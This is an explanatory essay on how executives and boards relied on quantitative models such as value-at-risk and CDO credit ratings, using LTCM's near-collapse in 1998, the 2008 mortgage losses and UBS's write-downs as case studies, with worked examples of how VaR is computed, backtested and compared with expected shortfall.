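# Executive deference to quantitative models in Long-Term Capital Management and the 2008 crisis

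## What did executives rely on, and what went wrong in 1998 and 2008?

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, nearly collapsed in September 1998. Hedge funds are private investment partnerships open only to wealthy individuals and institutions. Nine years later, several of the world's largest banks and insurers began to lose tens of billions of dollars on securities made from home loans, and their losses helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. In both episodes, senior people relied on mathematical models to take very large risks, and the losses far exceeded anything the models' users had thought likely.

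Two kinds of model matter most here. Value-at-risk (VaR) models estimate the loss that a portfolio has a set probability of not exceeding over a set period. Credit models estimate how many borrowers in a pool will default and how correlated those defaults will be. Bank executives mostly saw the models' outputs, such as a dollar figure in a report or a letter grade like AAA. Some of LTCM's partners, by contrast, had helped create the theory behind the models.

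### LTCM, 1994 to 1998

John Meriwether, a former vice chairman of the investment bank Salomon Brothers, founded LTCM in February 1994 with a team that included two future Nobel laureates. The fund looked for similar securities whose prices had drifted apart and bet that the gap would close. Fleming and Liu, in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, put its return at 20 percent in the first year, 43 and 41 percent in the next two, and 17 percent in 1997.

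Each bet earned very little per dollar, so LTCM borrowed heavily to increase its returns. Leverage is the ratio of a firm's assets to its owners' capital. At 25-to-1, a 1 percent rise in the assets adds 25 percent to the capital, before interest, and a 4 percent fall wipes the capital out. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of three other federal agencies, examined the fund in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). It found more than $125 billion of assets on the fund's balance sheet at the end of August 1998. It calculated leverage of more than 25-to-1 even on the $4.8 billion of capital the fund had at the start of the year. On the $2.3 billion left at the end of August, the ratio comes to about 54-to-1. LTCM had chosen some of this leverage by returning about $2.7 billion to its investors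 at the end of 1997, apparently without reducing its positions.

LTCM also used derivatives heavily. These are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a bond or a share index. Traders use them to bet and to hedge, or take a second position that should gain when the first one loses. The fund's derivatives had a total notional value of more than $1.4 trillion. Notional value is the sum used to calculate payments, and the amount at risk is much smaller.

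Many derivatives are private contracts in which each side, called a counterparty, loses money if the other cannot pay. Counterparties protect themselves by holding collateral, usually cash or government bonds, and ask for more as prices move against the other side. LTCM had about fifty derivatives counterparties, plus about seventy-five in the market for short-term loans secured on bonds. Most of the derivatives counterparties held enough collateral to cover what LTCM would owe at that day's prices. Few had asked for collateral to cover increases in that debt before they could close the contracts, and in a panic their losses come from those increases.

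On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and stopped payments on its debt, and investors around the world rushed into whatever was safest and easiest to sell. The price gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow widened in almost every market. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, 44 percent of its value. Its positions were too large to sell without pushing prices further against it, and counterparties' daily demands for collateral drained its cash.

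On 18 September LTCM's officials contacted William McDonough, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to Fleming and Liu, a team from the New York Fed visited two days later and only then grasped the scale of the positions. On 23 September a group led by Warren Buffett offered $250 million to buy out the partners and a further $3.75 billion for the fund, but the offer lapsed at its 12:30 deadline, reportedly because of legal problems. By about six that evening, fourteen banks and brokerage firms had agreed to put in $3.625 billion for 90 percent of the fund. The New York Fed hosted the talks but lent no money. The firms had good reason to pay, since LTCM estimated that a default would cost its seventeen largest counterparties between $3 billion and $5 billion. The firms had their money back by the end of 1999.

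A hedge fund's survival normally concerns only its investors, but officials stepped in because they feared systemic risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* defines this as the possibility that trouble at one firm spreads to others and eventually reduces jobs and investment in the wider economy.

### Mortgage securities, 2007 and 2008

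The second episode turned on a product that LTCM hardly needed. A bank that has made thousands of home loans can pool them and sell investors a claim on the borrowers' payments, a mortgage-backed security. It can also cut the claim into tranches, slices that absorb losses in a fixed order. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, use cut-offs at 6 and 12 percent of the pool. On a pool of $100 million, losses would then fall like this:

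| Loss on the pool | Junior tranche ($6m) | Mezzanine tranche ($6m) | Senior tranche ($88m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | loses $4m | loses nothing | loses nothing |
| $10m | loses all $6m | loses $4m | loses nothing |
| $30m | loses all $6m | loses all $6m | loses $18m, about a fifth |

The senior tranche is safer than the average loan in the pool because the other two tranches absorb losses first. How much safer depends on default correlation, the tendency of borrowers to default together. Coval and colleagues give an example with two bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and a senior claim that fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1 percent of the time. If the bonds always default together, it fails 10 percent of the time and is no safer than either bond. Banks and rating agencies estimated the risk of joint default with a family of formulas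 called the Gaussian copula.

A credit rating is an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to pay, or how much a lender should expect to lose. Ratings run from AAA down to BBB, the lowest investment grade, and then into speculative grades. When Coval and colleagues filled simulated pools with bonds just below investment grade and assumed a modest correlation, the senior 88 percent still qualified for AAA. They cite the rating agency Fitch, which counted about 60 percent of the world's structured products as AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds.

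The lower slices of mortgage securities were hard to sell, so bankers pooled slices from many securities into a new one, a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and cut that into tranches. *The CDO Machine* (2011), a chapter by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel Congress set up to explain the crisis, quotes one banker as saying that this "created the investor". The rating agencies gave most of the tranches AAA, reasoning that if one of the pooled slices went bad, the next probably would not.

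The table shows why this was fragile. If a CDO owns only the mezzanine slices of a hundred such pools and every pool loses $12 million, all its slices are worthless, and so is its own AAA tranche. Actual margins were thinner. In *Collateral Damage*, Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012) calculated that losses of about 8 percent on subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit, were enough to wipe out the typical BBB slice. They counted 727 CDOs of this general type, issued between 1999 and 2007 for $641 billion, and estimated that $420 billion (65 percent) would be written off.

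The firms that had created collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) took much of the loss. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the Swiss bank UBS often kept the super-senior tranche, which was the last to take losses and which the industry regarded as safer than AAA. The American insurer AIG sold credit default swaps on such tranches. Holders paid AIG a regular premium, and AIG promised to cover their losses.

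House prices began to fall, and subprime borrowers defaulted in large numbers. The subprime lender New Century Financial filed for bankruptcy on 2 April 2007. One of two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns stopped repaying its investors on 7 June, and the bank liquidated both funds on 31 July, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Post-Crisis Use of Financial Market Data in Bank Supervision* (2012). On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could not value their mortgage assets. Merrill Lynch reported write-downs of $7.9 billion on CDOs and subprime mortgages in its earnings release of 24 October. Its chief executive, Stan O'Neal, left within a week, and Citigroup's, Charles Prince, left on 4 November, according to Benefits Canada.

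That same day Citigroup published *Citi's Sub-Prime Related Exposure in Securities and Banking* (2007), which put its direct subprime exposure at about $55 billion, including $43 billion in super-senior CDO tranches. The bank estimated that the total had lost between $8 billion and $11 billion of value in five weeks. The super-senior tranches had no market price, so Citigroup estimated their value, and therefore the size of the loss, with a model that used a forecast of house prices among other inputs. It wrote off $17.4 billion for the fourth quarter.

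Creditors funded the rescue of LTCM, but public money funded the rescues of 2008. The New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline* gives the dates. In March the Federal Reserve made an emergency loan to Bear Stearns, and JPMorgan agreed to buy the bank for $2 a share, later raised to $10. On 15 September the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy and Bank of America took over Merrill Lynch. The next day the Fed lent AIG $85 billion. In October the Treasury announced that it would put $250 billion of capital into banks, and nine large ones accepted. Citigroup received about $25 billion that month and another $20 billion on 31 December, according to the chair of the Congressional Oversight Panel. On 23 November federal agencies had also promised Citigroup a further loan if it needed one.

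CDO models do not explain all of this, because a bank can fail from holding too much property or short-term debt even if no formula is involved. Lehman had built up property holdings and related securities worth more than four times its equity, and Bear Stearns depended on loans that it had to renew every night.

### Who could see what

In a large bank, a risk figure passes through several people before it reaches the top. Quants, the specialists who build the models, know the assumptions and data behind them but seldom decide what the bank buys. Traders know the positions and the market, and their bonuses depend on profit. Risk managers add up exposures across desks and compare them with limits, relying on quants for the method and often on traders for prices. The chief executive sees a summary of that work, and board directors, who meet a few times a year to approve how much risk the firm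 may take, see a further condensed version. Regulators can demand more information than other outsiders can, but they have to know what to ask for.

LTCM had almost no such chain. The partners who understood the models also ran the fund, and the President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that nobody else limited its size or leverage. Each counterparty saw its own trades with LTCM, plus balance sheets and income statements that gave little idea of where the fund's risks were concentrated, so no single lender could add up the fund's total positions.

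In the mortgage business the information existed, but people at one stage assumed that someone at another had checked it. Michael Lamont, who had helped run the CDO business at Deutsche Bank, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that judging the assumptions in the rating agencies' models was not his job. Wing Chau, whose firms chose the securities that went into CDOs, said that he had relied on the ratings too. Less information reached senior executives. The Commission found that AIG's senior managers did not know the terms of their own company's swaps, and that Merrill Lynch's top management was surprised by the size of its super-senior holdings. Regulators were hardly better informed. A month before Lehman failed, the New York Fed was still asking for information about Lehman's derivatives.

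### Deference and its sources

Deference means acting on the output of a model, an expert or a system without independently checking it. This is often sensible, because no chief executive can rebuild every calculation in a bank. The interesting question is why a particular person did not check in a particular case.

Executives may defer to a model because they believe its output is right. LTCM's partners are the most likely example, since they kept large stakes in the fund and lost most of them. Executives may also use an output as strategic cover, to justify a choice they wanted to make anyway. The Commission had this in mind when it wrote that "risk management became risk justification", and bankers, CDO managers and rating agencies had a motive for it because they all earned fees on the volume of securities sold.

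A person may also defer to a model because a rule prescribes it. Miller (2023), in *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis*, points to the Recourse Rule, an American regulation that let large banks hold less capital against the highest-rated CDO tranches. A bank that bought AAA tranches for this reason needed no opinion on whether they deserved the rating. Others defer through inattention, as Prince did when he took the AAA rating as a reason to look elsewhere and never weighed the model's output. In testimony quoted by HousingWire, he told the Commission that hearing of $40 billion of AAA paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet "would not in any way have excited my attention".

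These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, and one person can have several. One way to distinguish them is to ask what the executive would have done if the risk estimate or credit rating had been worse. Someone who trusts the model would cut the position, while someone who wants protection from blame would look for a different model or a rating agency likely to give a better grade. A bank following a rule would do only what the new rating required. An inattentive executive might start paying attention, or might never hear about the worse result.

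Sometimes it is unclear whether there was deference. LTCM maintained that its fund was about as risky as an unleveraged investment in the S&P 500 index. The Working Group could not establish whether the fund's lenders simply accepted this or had their own models that gave a similar answer. Only simple acceptance would be deference, though the lenders' own models were probably a weak check if they had been fitted to the same calm years.

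### The popular account

The evidence only partly supports the usual story that naive executives believed formulas built by clever people. *The Russian Debt Default, 25 Years Later* (Earle, 2024) blames LTCM's fall on both too much leverage and "academic overconfidence". The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote that banks and rating agencies had let mathematical models replace judgment "in too many instances", but it blamed the 2008 crisis on human action and inaction and expressly not on "computer models gone haywire". Its report contains evidence of trust in models, of their use as cover, and of neglect.

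The explanation that executives deferred to models fits some cases better than others. It fits LTCM badly in one respect, because the people who relied on the models there were far from naive about them. LTCM's models did understate the risk, but the partners themselves decided how much risk to carry on each dollar of capital, and higher leverage promised them higher returns and fees. At the top of Citigroup, the problem looks more like neglect than belief in models. In CDO ratings, there is evidence of the opposite problem, a rating agency departing from its model and doing worse. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that the direct output of the agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the CDOs received.

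## How does value-at-risk reduce a bank's risk to one number?

A large bank holds shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives on dozens of trading desks, and its chief executive would learn very little from a list of them all. Linsmeier and Pearson (1996), in *Risk Measurement*, give the example of a company that had bet against the German mark and held Dutch guilders. Before the euro, the two currencies moved almost in step, so the company was running hardly any risk, but separate figures would have shown two large exposures. VaR measures every position in dollars of possible loss and lets gains on some offset losses on others.

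VaR requires a holding period and a probability. The one-day 99% VaR is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1 percent of days. For any holding period, the 99% VaR is a quantile of the loss, meaning the smallest amount that the loss has no more than a 1 percent chance of exceeding.

The figure is meaningless without both settings, and theory gives little guidance in choosing them. Linsmeier and Pearson note that JPMorgan's RiskMetrics system set the cut-off at the worst 5 percent of outcomes, while the oil company Mobil set it at 0.3 percent. VaR is easy to misread as a worst case. Nocera (2009), in *Risk Mismanagement*, points out that a firm with a 99% VaR of $50 million should lose at most that amount 99 percent of the time, and at least that amount the other 1 percent.

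### Three ways of computing it

Each method begins with a list of market factors, such as exchange rates and interest rates, and a formula for each position's value based on those factors. The methods differ in the source of the possible changes in the factors.

The variance-covariance method assumes that the changes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The quants then need only the correlations between factors and the standard deviation of each factor, which measures the typical size of its daily moves. For example, the value of a $1 billion portfolio might have a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, or $10 million. In a normal distribution, 1 percent of outcomes fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the one-day 99% VaR is 2.33 × $10 million, or about $23 million. For a 95% VaR, the multiplier is 1.65 and the result is $16.5 million.

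Correlations matter most when one position is meant to hedge another. Suppose a trader owns $1 billion of one security and has bet against $1 billion of a similar one, and each side has a daily standard deviation of $10 million. In millions of dollars, the standard deviation of the pair is √(10² + 10² − 2 × ρ × 10 × 10), where ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 0.95, this comes to $3.2 million and the VaR is about $7 million. Lowering the estimate of ρ to 0.5 triples the VaR to about $23 million, even though the positions haven't changed.

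Linsmeier and Pearson give the example of the Thai baht and the Japanese yen, which had long moved together against the dollar. Any of the usual methods would therefore have given a very low VaR for holding baht and betting against yen. When the baht collapsed in July 1997, that position would have lost heavily. LTCM similarly bought some securities and bet against similar ones.

In historical simulation, the bank calculates what today's portfolio would have gained or lost under the market moves of each of the last few hundred days, so it doesn't have to assume that those moves follow a bell curve. Linsmeier and Pearson do this for a single contract to pay $15 million and receive £10 million in 91 days, using the changes in the exchange rate and two interest rates from each of the 100 business days up to 20 May 1996. The results ranged from a gain of $212,050 to a loss of $143,207. The 95%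 VaR is the fifth-worst result, a loss of $97,230. The variance-covariance method gave $86,625 for the same contract on the same day, so the two methods differed by about 12 percent even on a very simple position.

In Monte Carlo simulation, the quants choose a statistical distribution for the market factors, and a computer draws thousands of imaginary days from it. The bank revalues the portfolio for each day and reads off the loss at the cut-off, as in historical simulation. This method works well for options, whose value does not change in proportion to the price of the underlying asset. But the quants might choose the wrong distribution.

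The method affects how well a senior manager can check a value-at-risk figure. An executive can question a historical simulation by asking which past days produced the figure. Linsmeier and Pearson thought that the key step of the variance-covariance method would be a "black box" to people without technical training, and that the key steps of Monte Carlo were "simply alien to most people". An executive who acts on a figure from either of these two methods is usually deferring to the quantitative analysts.

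### From one day to ten

A bank may need longer than a day to sell its positions. The usual shortcut is to multiply the one-day VaR by the square root of the number of days. The square root of 10 is about 3.16, so the $23 million becomes about $74 million over ten days. This assumes that daily moves are independent, so their variances add. Ten days then have ten times the variance of one day and √10 times the standard deviation.

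Christoffersen, Diebold and Schuermann (1998) explain in *Horizon Problems and Extreme Events in Financial Risk Management* that standard deviations scale in this way if each day's return is independent of the others and comes from the same distribution. Quantiles such as VaR scale this way only if returns are also normal. The bank must also hold the same portfolio throughout, which a busy trading desk never does.

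Real markets don't meet the first condition, because turbulent days come in clusters. Christoffersen and colleagues simulated returns with realistic clustering and compared the scaled 90-day volatility with the true figure. The scaled figure was right on average but fluctuated far too much. Sudden jumps in price cause a more dangerous error. Duellmann, Aramonte and colleagues (2011), in *Messages from the academic literature on risk measurement for the trading book*, reviewed the research for the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. They cite a study in which scaling systematically understated risk when prices could jump, and the error grew as the period lengthened. They had no ready replacement, however, and accepted that the shortcut was useful in practice.

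### What the number leaves out

VaR marks the point where the worst 1 percent of days begins, but it does not measure how bad those days get. Suppose a desk holds a position with a 0.5 percent chance each day of losing $500 million, and no chance of any other loss. The chance of at least one such loss in a year of 250 trading days is about 71 percent, but the position's 99% VaR is zero because it loses nothing on 99.5 percent of days. If a bank adds the position to the $1 billion portfolio and the two are independent, VaR rises from about $23 million to about $26 million. If the $500 million loss can come only on days when the rest of the portfolio is already losing more than $23 million, as in a crash, VaR does not rise at all.

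The result also depends on which past days go into the estimate. The same portfolio has a VaR of about $12 million if its daily standard deviation was 0.5 percent over a calm period, and about $47 million after a period at 2 percent. According to Nocera, VaR systems generally used about two years of data, so in early 2007 their data came from the last years of the housing boom. A longer window would have included more bad days, but it also makes VaR slower to react when markets turn, and many banks preferred methods that react quickly. Duellmann and colleagues report the criticism that capital rules based on such methods let banks hold less capital in good times and require more in bad ones, which may amplify booms and busts in lending.

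Assuming that returns follow a normal distribution introduces another error. Under that assumption, the $1 billion portfolio should lose at least $50 million in a day, or five standard deviations, about once in 14,000 years. In October 1987, American share prices fell by more than 20 percent in one day, which would be twenty standard deviations for a portfolio like this one. Linsmeier and Pearson knew that extreme moves are more common than the normal distribution implies, but still thought it a reasonable approximation for calculating VaR. The approximation is easier to defend for a 95% VaR, which banks can check against plenty of data, than for larger, rarer losses.

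Banks also calculate VaR from quoted prices, as if they could always sell at them. Duellmann and colleagues distinguish two costs that this ignores. The first comes from the ordinary gap between buying and selling prices, and a bank can add it to its VaR. If the gap widens to 2 percent in a bad market, selling the $1 billion portfolio costs half of that, or $10 million, which raises the VaR to $33 million. The second is the fall in price that a seller causes by selling a lot at once. It depends on the size of the position and on who else is selling, and most banks had not included it in their models. This second cost kept LTCM from selling its way out of trouble in September 1998.

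A firm can also run out of cash before the holding period ends. Ten-day VaR measures the loss at the end of the tenth day, but a lender may demand collateral on the third. One study in the Basel review found that including losses during the period always gave higher figures than standard VaR, sometimes several times as high. VaR also did not distinguish between a firm funded with long-term bonds and one funded with loans that lenders could call in at any time. Aaron Brown, a former risk manager at Morgan Stanley, told Nocera that such loans can "blow you up in two minutes".

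### Moving risk into the tail

Till Guldimann ran the JPMorgan team that devised VaR. He told Nocera that before VaR, when a trader wanted a higher limit, Guldimann could only ask around about whether the trader knew what he was doing. VaR let him compare each trader's profits with the risk behind them. Banks then began to pay managers partly for making profits with low reported risk, which gave the managers a reason to look for risks that VaR would miss.

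Guldimann says they loaded up on "asymmetric risk positions", which nearly always earn a little and very rarely lose a great deal. His example is selling credit default swaps, where the chance of having to pay out seemed so small that it fell outside the 99 percent. The risk consultant Marc Groz, who calls this "stuffing risk into the tails", gave Nocera the example of a put option, which is the right to sell shares at a fixed price. A manager who borrows money to buy shares will usually raise the VaR. If he instead sells a put whose fixed price is below the market price, the VaR may not change, although a steep fall in the shares would cost him a great deal.

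A trader could take on ten positions like the one with a 0.5 percent chance of losing $500 million, all tied to the same event. Their combined 99% VaR would still be zero, but the possible loss would be $5 billion. Whatever the trader earned for taking them on would look like profit made without risk.

Traders can also get around the VaR limit with ordinary positions. As Linsmeier and Pearson explained, traders know whether the past hundred days were typical of the market, so they know which positions are riskier than the system estimates. A trader can fill the limit with those positions and expose the firm to more risk than its risk committee intended.

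It is hard to know how much of this was deliberate, since Guldimann's account is one insider's recollection. But even without any intent, a bank that gives more money to whoever earns the most per dollar of VaR will tend to favor people who risk rare, large losses, including some who sincerely believe the loss will never come. A model by Basak and Shapiro, which Duellmann and colleagues cite, offers some theoretical support for this worry. In it, investors who had to manage their risk by VaR often chose larger risky holdings than other investors did, and lost more when losses came.

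### Coherence and expected shortfall

What should a sound measure of risk look like? Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called a measure coherent if it has all of them:

- **Monotonicity:** if one portfolio does at least as badly as another in every outcome, its risk figure is at least as high.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every position doubles the figure.
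- **Translation:** adding a fixed sum of cash lowers the figure by that sum.
- **Subadditivity:** the figure for two portfolios together is no higher than the sum of their separate figures.

VaR has the first three properties but can fail the fourth. Suppose a bond has a 4 percent chance of defaulting and costing its owner $100 million, and otherwise pays in full. Its 95% VaR is zero, because it pays 96 percent of the time. Now suppose a bank owns two such bonds from unrelated borrowers. The chance that both pay is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16 percent, so the chance of at least one default is 7.84 percent. Because that is more than 5 percent, the pair's VaR is $100 million. If the bank had put all the money into one borrower's bonds, its VaR would have stayed at zero. A manager trying to minimize VaR would therefore choose the less diversified portfolio.

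With a subadditive measure, a risk manager can give each trading desk a limit and be sure that the whole firm's risk is no more than the sum of the limits. With VaR, the firm's risk can exceed that sum. Two desks could each hold one of these bonds and each report a VaR of zero, while the firm's VaR was $100 million.

The best-known alternative is expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 5 percent of outcomes, or another chosen share. It is always coherent. For a single bond, the worst 5 percent consists of the 4 percent of outcomes in which it defaults and 1 percent in which it pays, so the average loss is $80 million. For the two different bonds, the worst 5 percent consists of the 0.16 percent in which both default and 4.84 percent in which only one does, so the average loss is about $103 million.

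| Holding | 95% VaR | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One bond | $0 | $80m |
| Twice as much of the same bond | $0 | $160m |
| Two bonds from unrelated borrowers | $100m | $103m |

Expected shortfall ranks the diversified pair as safer than the concentrated holding, the reverse of the VaR ranking. It also reflects large tail losses that VaR can miss. The position with a 0.5 percent chance of losing $500 million has a 99% VaR of zero but a 99% expected shortfall of $250 million. For the ordinary $1 billion portfolio, assuming a normal distribution, the two measures are close, with a VaR of about $23 million and an expected shortfall of about $27 million.

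Expected shortfall cannot make up for missing data. If the bank uses historical simulation and its history contains no defaults, value-at-risk and expected shortfall will both be zero. Expected shortfall is also harder to estimate and test than value-at-risk because it averages a few extreme losses, though Duellmann and colleagues concluded that researchers had answered much of this criticism.

Researchers disagree about how often VaR's failure of subadditivity matters. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity Re-Examined*, proved that VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail unless extreme losses are so common that the average loss is undefined. They concluded that the average is defined for most financial assets. Duellmann and colleagues object that "far enough" might mean well beyond the 99 percent level, and cite later work that found violations at 99 percent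 for fairly ordinary assets.

I put little weight on this disagreement for the 2008 crisis, because Daníelsson and colleagues themselves list exceptions that look a lot like mortgage tranches. These exceptions include currencies that stay pegged until a sudden devaluation, and risky bonds that either pay a steady income or default.

### Backtesting

VaR has a great advantage over vaguer statements about risk because a bank can check it. Backtesting compares each day's VaR with that day's profit or loss and counts the exceptions, which are the days when the loss exceeded VaR. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set the standard version, which uses one-day 99% VaR and about 250 trading days. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions over that period.

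| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | Usually nothing |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | The supervisor asks about the model and may raise the bank's capital requirement, by more for each exception |
| 10 or more | Red | The supervisor presumes that the model is faulty and can forbid its use |

The Committee used three zones because a single pass mark cannot reliably separate accurate models from inaccurate ones with only a year of data. An accurate model will have five or more exceptions about 11 percent of the time by chance. A model that covers only 98 percent of days, and so fails twice as often as it should, will still land in the green zone about 44 percent of the time.

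Customer fees can hide a faulty model if a bank counts them in its daily profit, so the Basel Committee urged banks to run a second backtest on the profit they would have made by leaving their positions unchanged. The backtests used one-day figures because a bank's holdings change too much over ten days, so a good result is weak evidence for the ten-day VaR that the capital rules used. The Committee's later *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in force since January 2022, also covers backtesting of individual trading desks.

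The more basic limitation is that the standard backtest counts the days when losses exceed VaR but ignores the size of those losses. A desk whose only position has a 0.5% daily chance of losing $500 million would correctly report a 99% VaR of zero. It could lose $500 million four times in a year, $2 billion in all, and remain in the green zone. Backtesting can show that a VaR model is accurate, but even an accurate VaR describes only how often losses exceed a threshold.

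### The case for VaR

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader and VaR's best-known critic, thought that a measure that left out the worst 1 percent of outcomes did more harm than good. Most of the specialists Nocera interviewed disagreed. Brown argued that the other 99 percent also matters, because a firm that ignores its everyday risks will not stay in business. Richard Bookstaber, a hedge-fund risk manager, criticized VaR for half an hour but then said he would use it if he had to put a number on his firm's risk.

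Several of them cared more about changes in VaR than about its level. Christopher Donohue, who led research at the Global Association of Risk Professionals, said he cared little whether the figure was 42 on a given day. He wanted to know what it had been the day before and where it was heading. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, described a mortgage trade whose VaR rose from $1 million to $6 million in a week. Such a rise shows that the trade has become riskier, even if $6 million is not the right figure. Brown found even a failing model useful, since a run of exceptions means that either the calculation is wrong or the market has stopped behaving normally.

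I find this defense convincing for shares, currencies and government bonds, which trade every day, so a change in the market soon shows up in the data. It is much weaker for assets that seldom trade. Viniar said that VaR works better for assets that are more liquid and have a longer history. Citigroup had no daily price moves from which to calculate a meaningful VaR for its super-senior tranches.

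## What did executives and boards do with the value-at-risk number?

Dennis Weatherstone had run JPMorgan's foreign-exchange trading before he became the bank's chairman, so he knew trading risk well. But according to Nocera, he didn't know whether the risk in the bank's bonds cancelled out the risk in its shares or added to it. His trading desks couldn't tell him. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) explains that each desk at a firm like this used whatever risk measure suited its own trades, and that measures such as sensitivity to crude oil and sensitivity to the yen can't be added together.

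VaR solved that problem, though JPMorgan's quants took about seven years to develop it, and many of the bank's traders and executives doubted at first that it could work. By the early 1990s, Weatherstone was getting a report at 4:15 every afternoon, just after the market closed. It showed each desk's estimated profit or loss beside its risk, with totals for the whole firm. Showing the two together is important because a desk that loses or earns far more than its risk figure suggests should be questioned. Weatherstone used the report to help judge whether the bank should take more risk or less.

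Weatherstone, VaR's most prominent early user, also helped set standards for other firms. In 1992 Gerald Corrigan, the president of the New York Fed, warned bankers that top management had to understand derivatives as well as "traders and rocket scientists" did. That summer the Group of 30, a body of senior financiers, officials and academics, asked Weatherstone to lead a study of the derivatives business. According to Holton, the resulting 1993 report made twenty recommendations. It advised dealers to revalue their positions at market prices every day, and to measure risk with both VaR and stress tests, which estimate the loss in a chosen bad scenario.

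### How the number became a standard

In 1993 JPMorgan made risk the theme of its annual client conference, and many clients asked to buy its system. The bank decided to give away the method and a lot of data under the name RiskMetrics. It also had a value-at-risk program called Fourfifteen that ran in Excel on an ordinary PC, and FX Markets, a trade publication, counted some forty institutions and companies using it. These firms could get a value-at-risk number without the years of internal argument through which JPMorgan's managers had learned how far to trust it. RiskMetrics became a separate company in September 1998, the month of LTCM's rescue, and its risk-management clients grew from about a dozen to more than 600.

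Two sets of regulators then gave executives reasons to care about VaR whether or not they found it useful. In 1997 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that required companies to publish figures on their market risk. They could report VaR, a sensitivity analysis or a table of their contracts. VaR became the main choice for financial firms, and Nocera writes that even those that had resisted it gave in.

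The Basel Committee's 1996 amendment to its capital rules had larger consequences because it let banks use their own VaR models, with their supervisors' approval, to calculate the capital they had to hold against their trading positions. Banks began doing so in 1998. The basic charge was normally at least three times the average ten-day 99% VaR over the previous sixty trading days, so a $1 billion portfolio whose ten-day VaR averaged $74 million would need about $220 million in capital.

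The multiplier of three was a margin for errors in the models, but it offers no protection when the modeled risk is zero. Under the amendment, a lower VaR also reduced the capital a bank had to hold. This gave executives a reason to favor a low number whether or not it was accurate, and Nocera reports that Wall Street firms had lobbied for the change.

### What the reports left out at UBS

Top executives usually knew their firm's VaR within minutes of the market's close. Boards, according to Nocera, heard the number "once or twice a year and thought it sounded good". He cites no survey for this, and practice surely varied. But a director who hears a VaR of $100 million in March and $120 million in September can conclude very little, because the figure doesn't show which positions produced it or how large they are.

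The Swiss bank UBS is the best-documented case of what a value-at-risk number can hide. In April 2008, it published a report to shareholders on its mortgage losses. UBS's general counsel and internal auditors prepared the underlying investigation with outside law firms and accountants, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the country's bank regulator, then examined the losses itself and confirmed the bank's conclusions in *Subprime Crisis* (2008). The two accounts are only partly independent, since the regulator built on UBS's inquiry.

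By mid-2007 UBS held about $50 billion of super-senior CDO tranches. Most came from CDOs its own staff had assembled, and they paid too little interest to attract outside buyers. The bank's risk staff relied heavily on the AAA ratings and treated the tranches as "VaR neutral", meaning that they added nothing to VaR, so key internal risk reports omitted them. Most business lines also had no limit on the face value of such holdings. A limit would have exposed the problem without any model.

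The totals that senior managers saw also left out any tranche that traders had hedged, even if the hedge covered only losses up to 2 to 4 percent of the tranche's value. On a $1 billion tranche, such a hedge would pay at most $40 million. UBS eventually wrote down its super-senior holdings by about $21.7 billion, or 43 percent. The same percentage loss on a $1 billion tranche would be $430 million. Before the crisis, nobody gave senior management a concise total of the bank's subprime positions.

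*Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) helps explain how a risk system could find so little risk in $50 billion of mortgage securities. The report, by the Senior Supervisors Group, a body of bank and securities regulators from five countries, compared eleven large firms. Super-senior tranches were new and seldom traded, so some firms used the price history of corporate bonds with the same top rating in their VaR models. The VaR of a tranche was then little more than its credit rating expressed in dollars. Several firms also based their stress tests on the same data, and the capital charge came from VaR. An executive could have been reassured to see that the VaR, the stress test and the capital charge agreed, although all three depended on the rating.

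UBS's leaders showed restraint by the measures they watched. The Commission found that they repeatedly refused to raise risk limits for lending to heavily indebted companies. But the super-senior holdings kept growing during the first half of 2007. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a summary on the trade site Risk.net, adds that UBS's investment bank depended on VaR and that the CDO and mortgage teams were asking for higher limits in 2007.

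They did have one warning that required no model, which was the rapid growth of the bank's balance sheet. Senior managers had been discussing it since 2005, but in March 2007 the group's risk subcommittee rejected a hard limit on the balance sheet. Executives had hoped to shrink it by other means. The Commission also blames overconfidence in the existing risk controls. To that extent this was deference, because the leaders could see the bank growing and were reassured by a risk system they had not tested.

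After an in-house hedge fund at UBS, Dillon Read Capital Management, lost money on subprime securities, the bank's internal auditors pointed out to the same subcommittee that AAA tranches of CDOs could lose value suddenly in a falling market. The subcommittee asked for a close study of whether the investment bank had similar risks, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

UBS had written down $18.7 billion by the end of 2007, according to FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes*, and the Commission put the total at about $42.8 billion by mid-2008. In early 2008, the bank removed its American mortgage positions from its daily VaR. Risk.net's *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* quotes the bank's explanation that VaR was "neither an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions" nor a suitable tool for controlling them.

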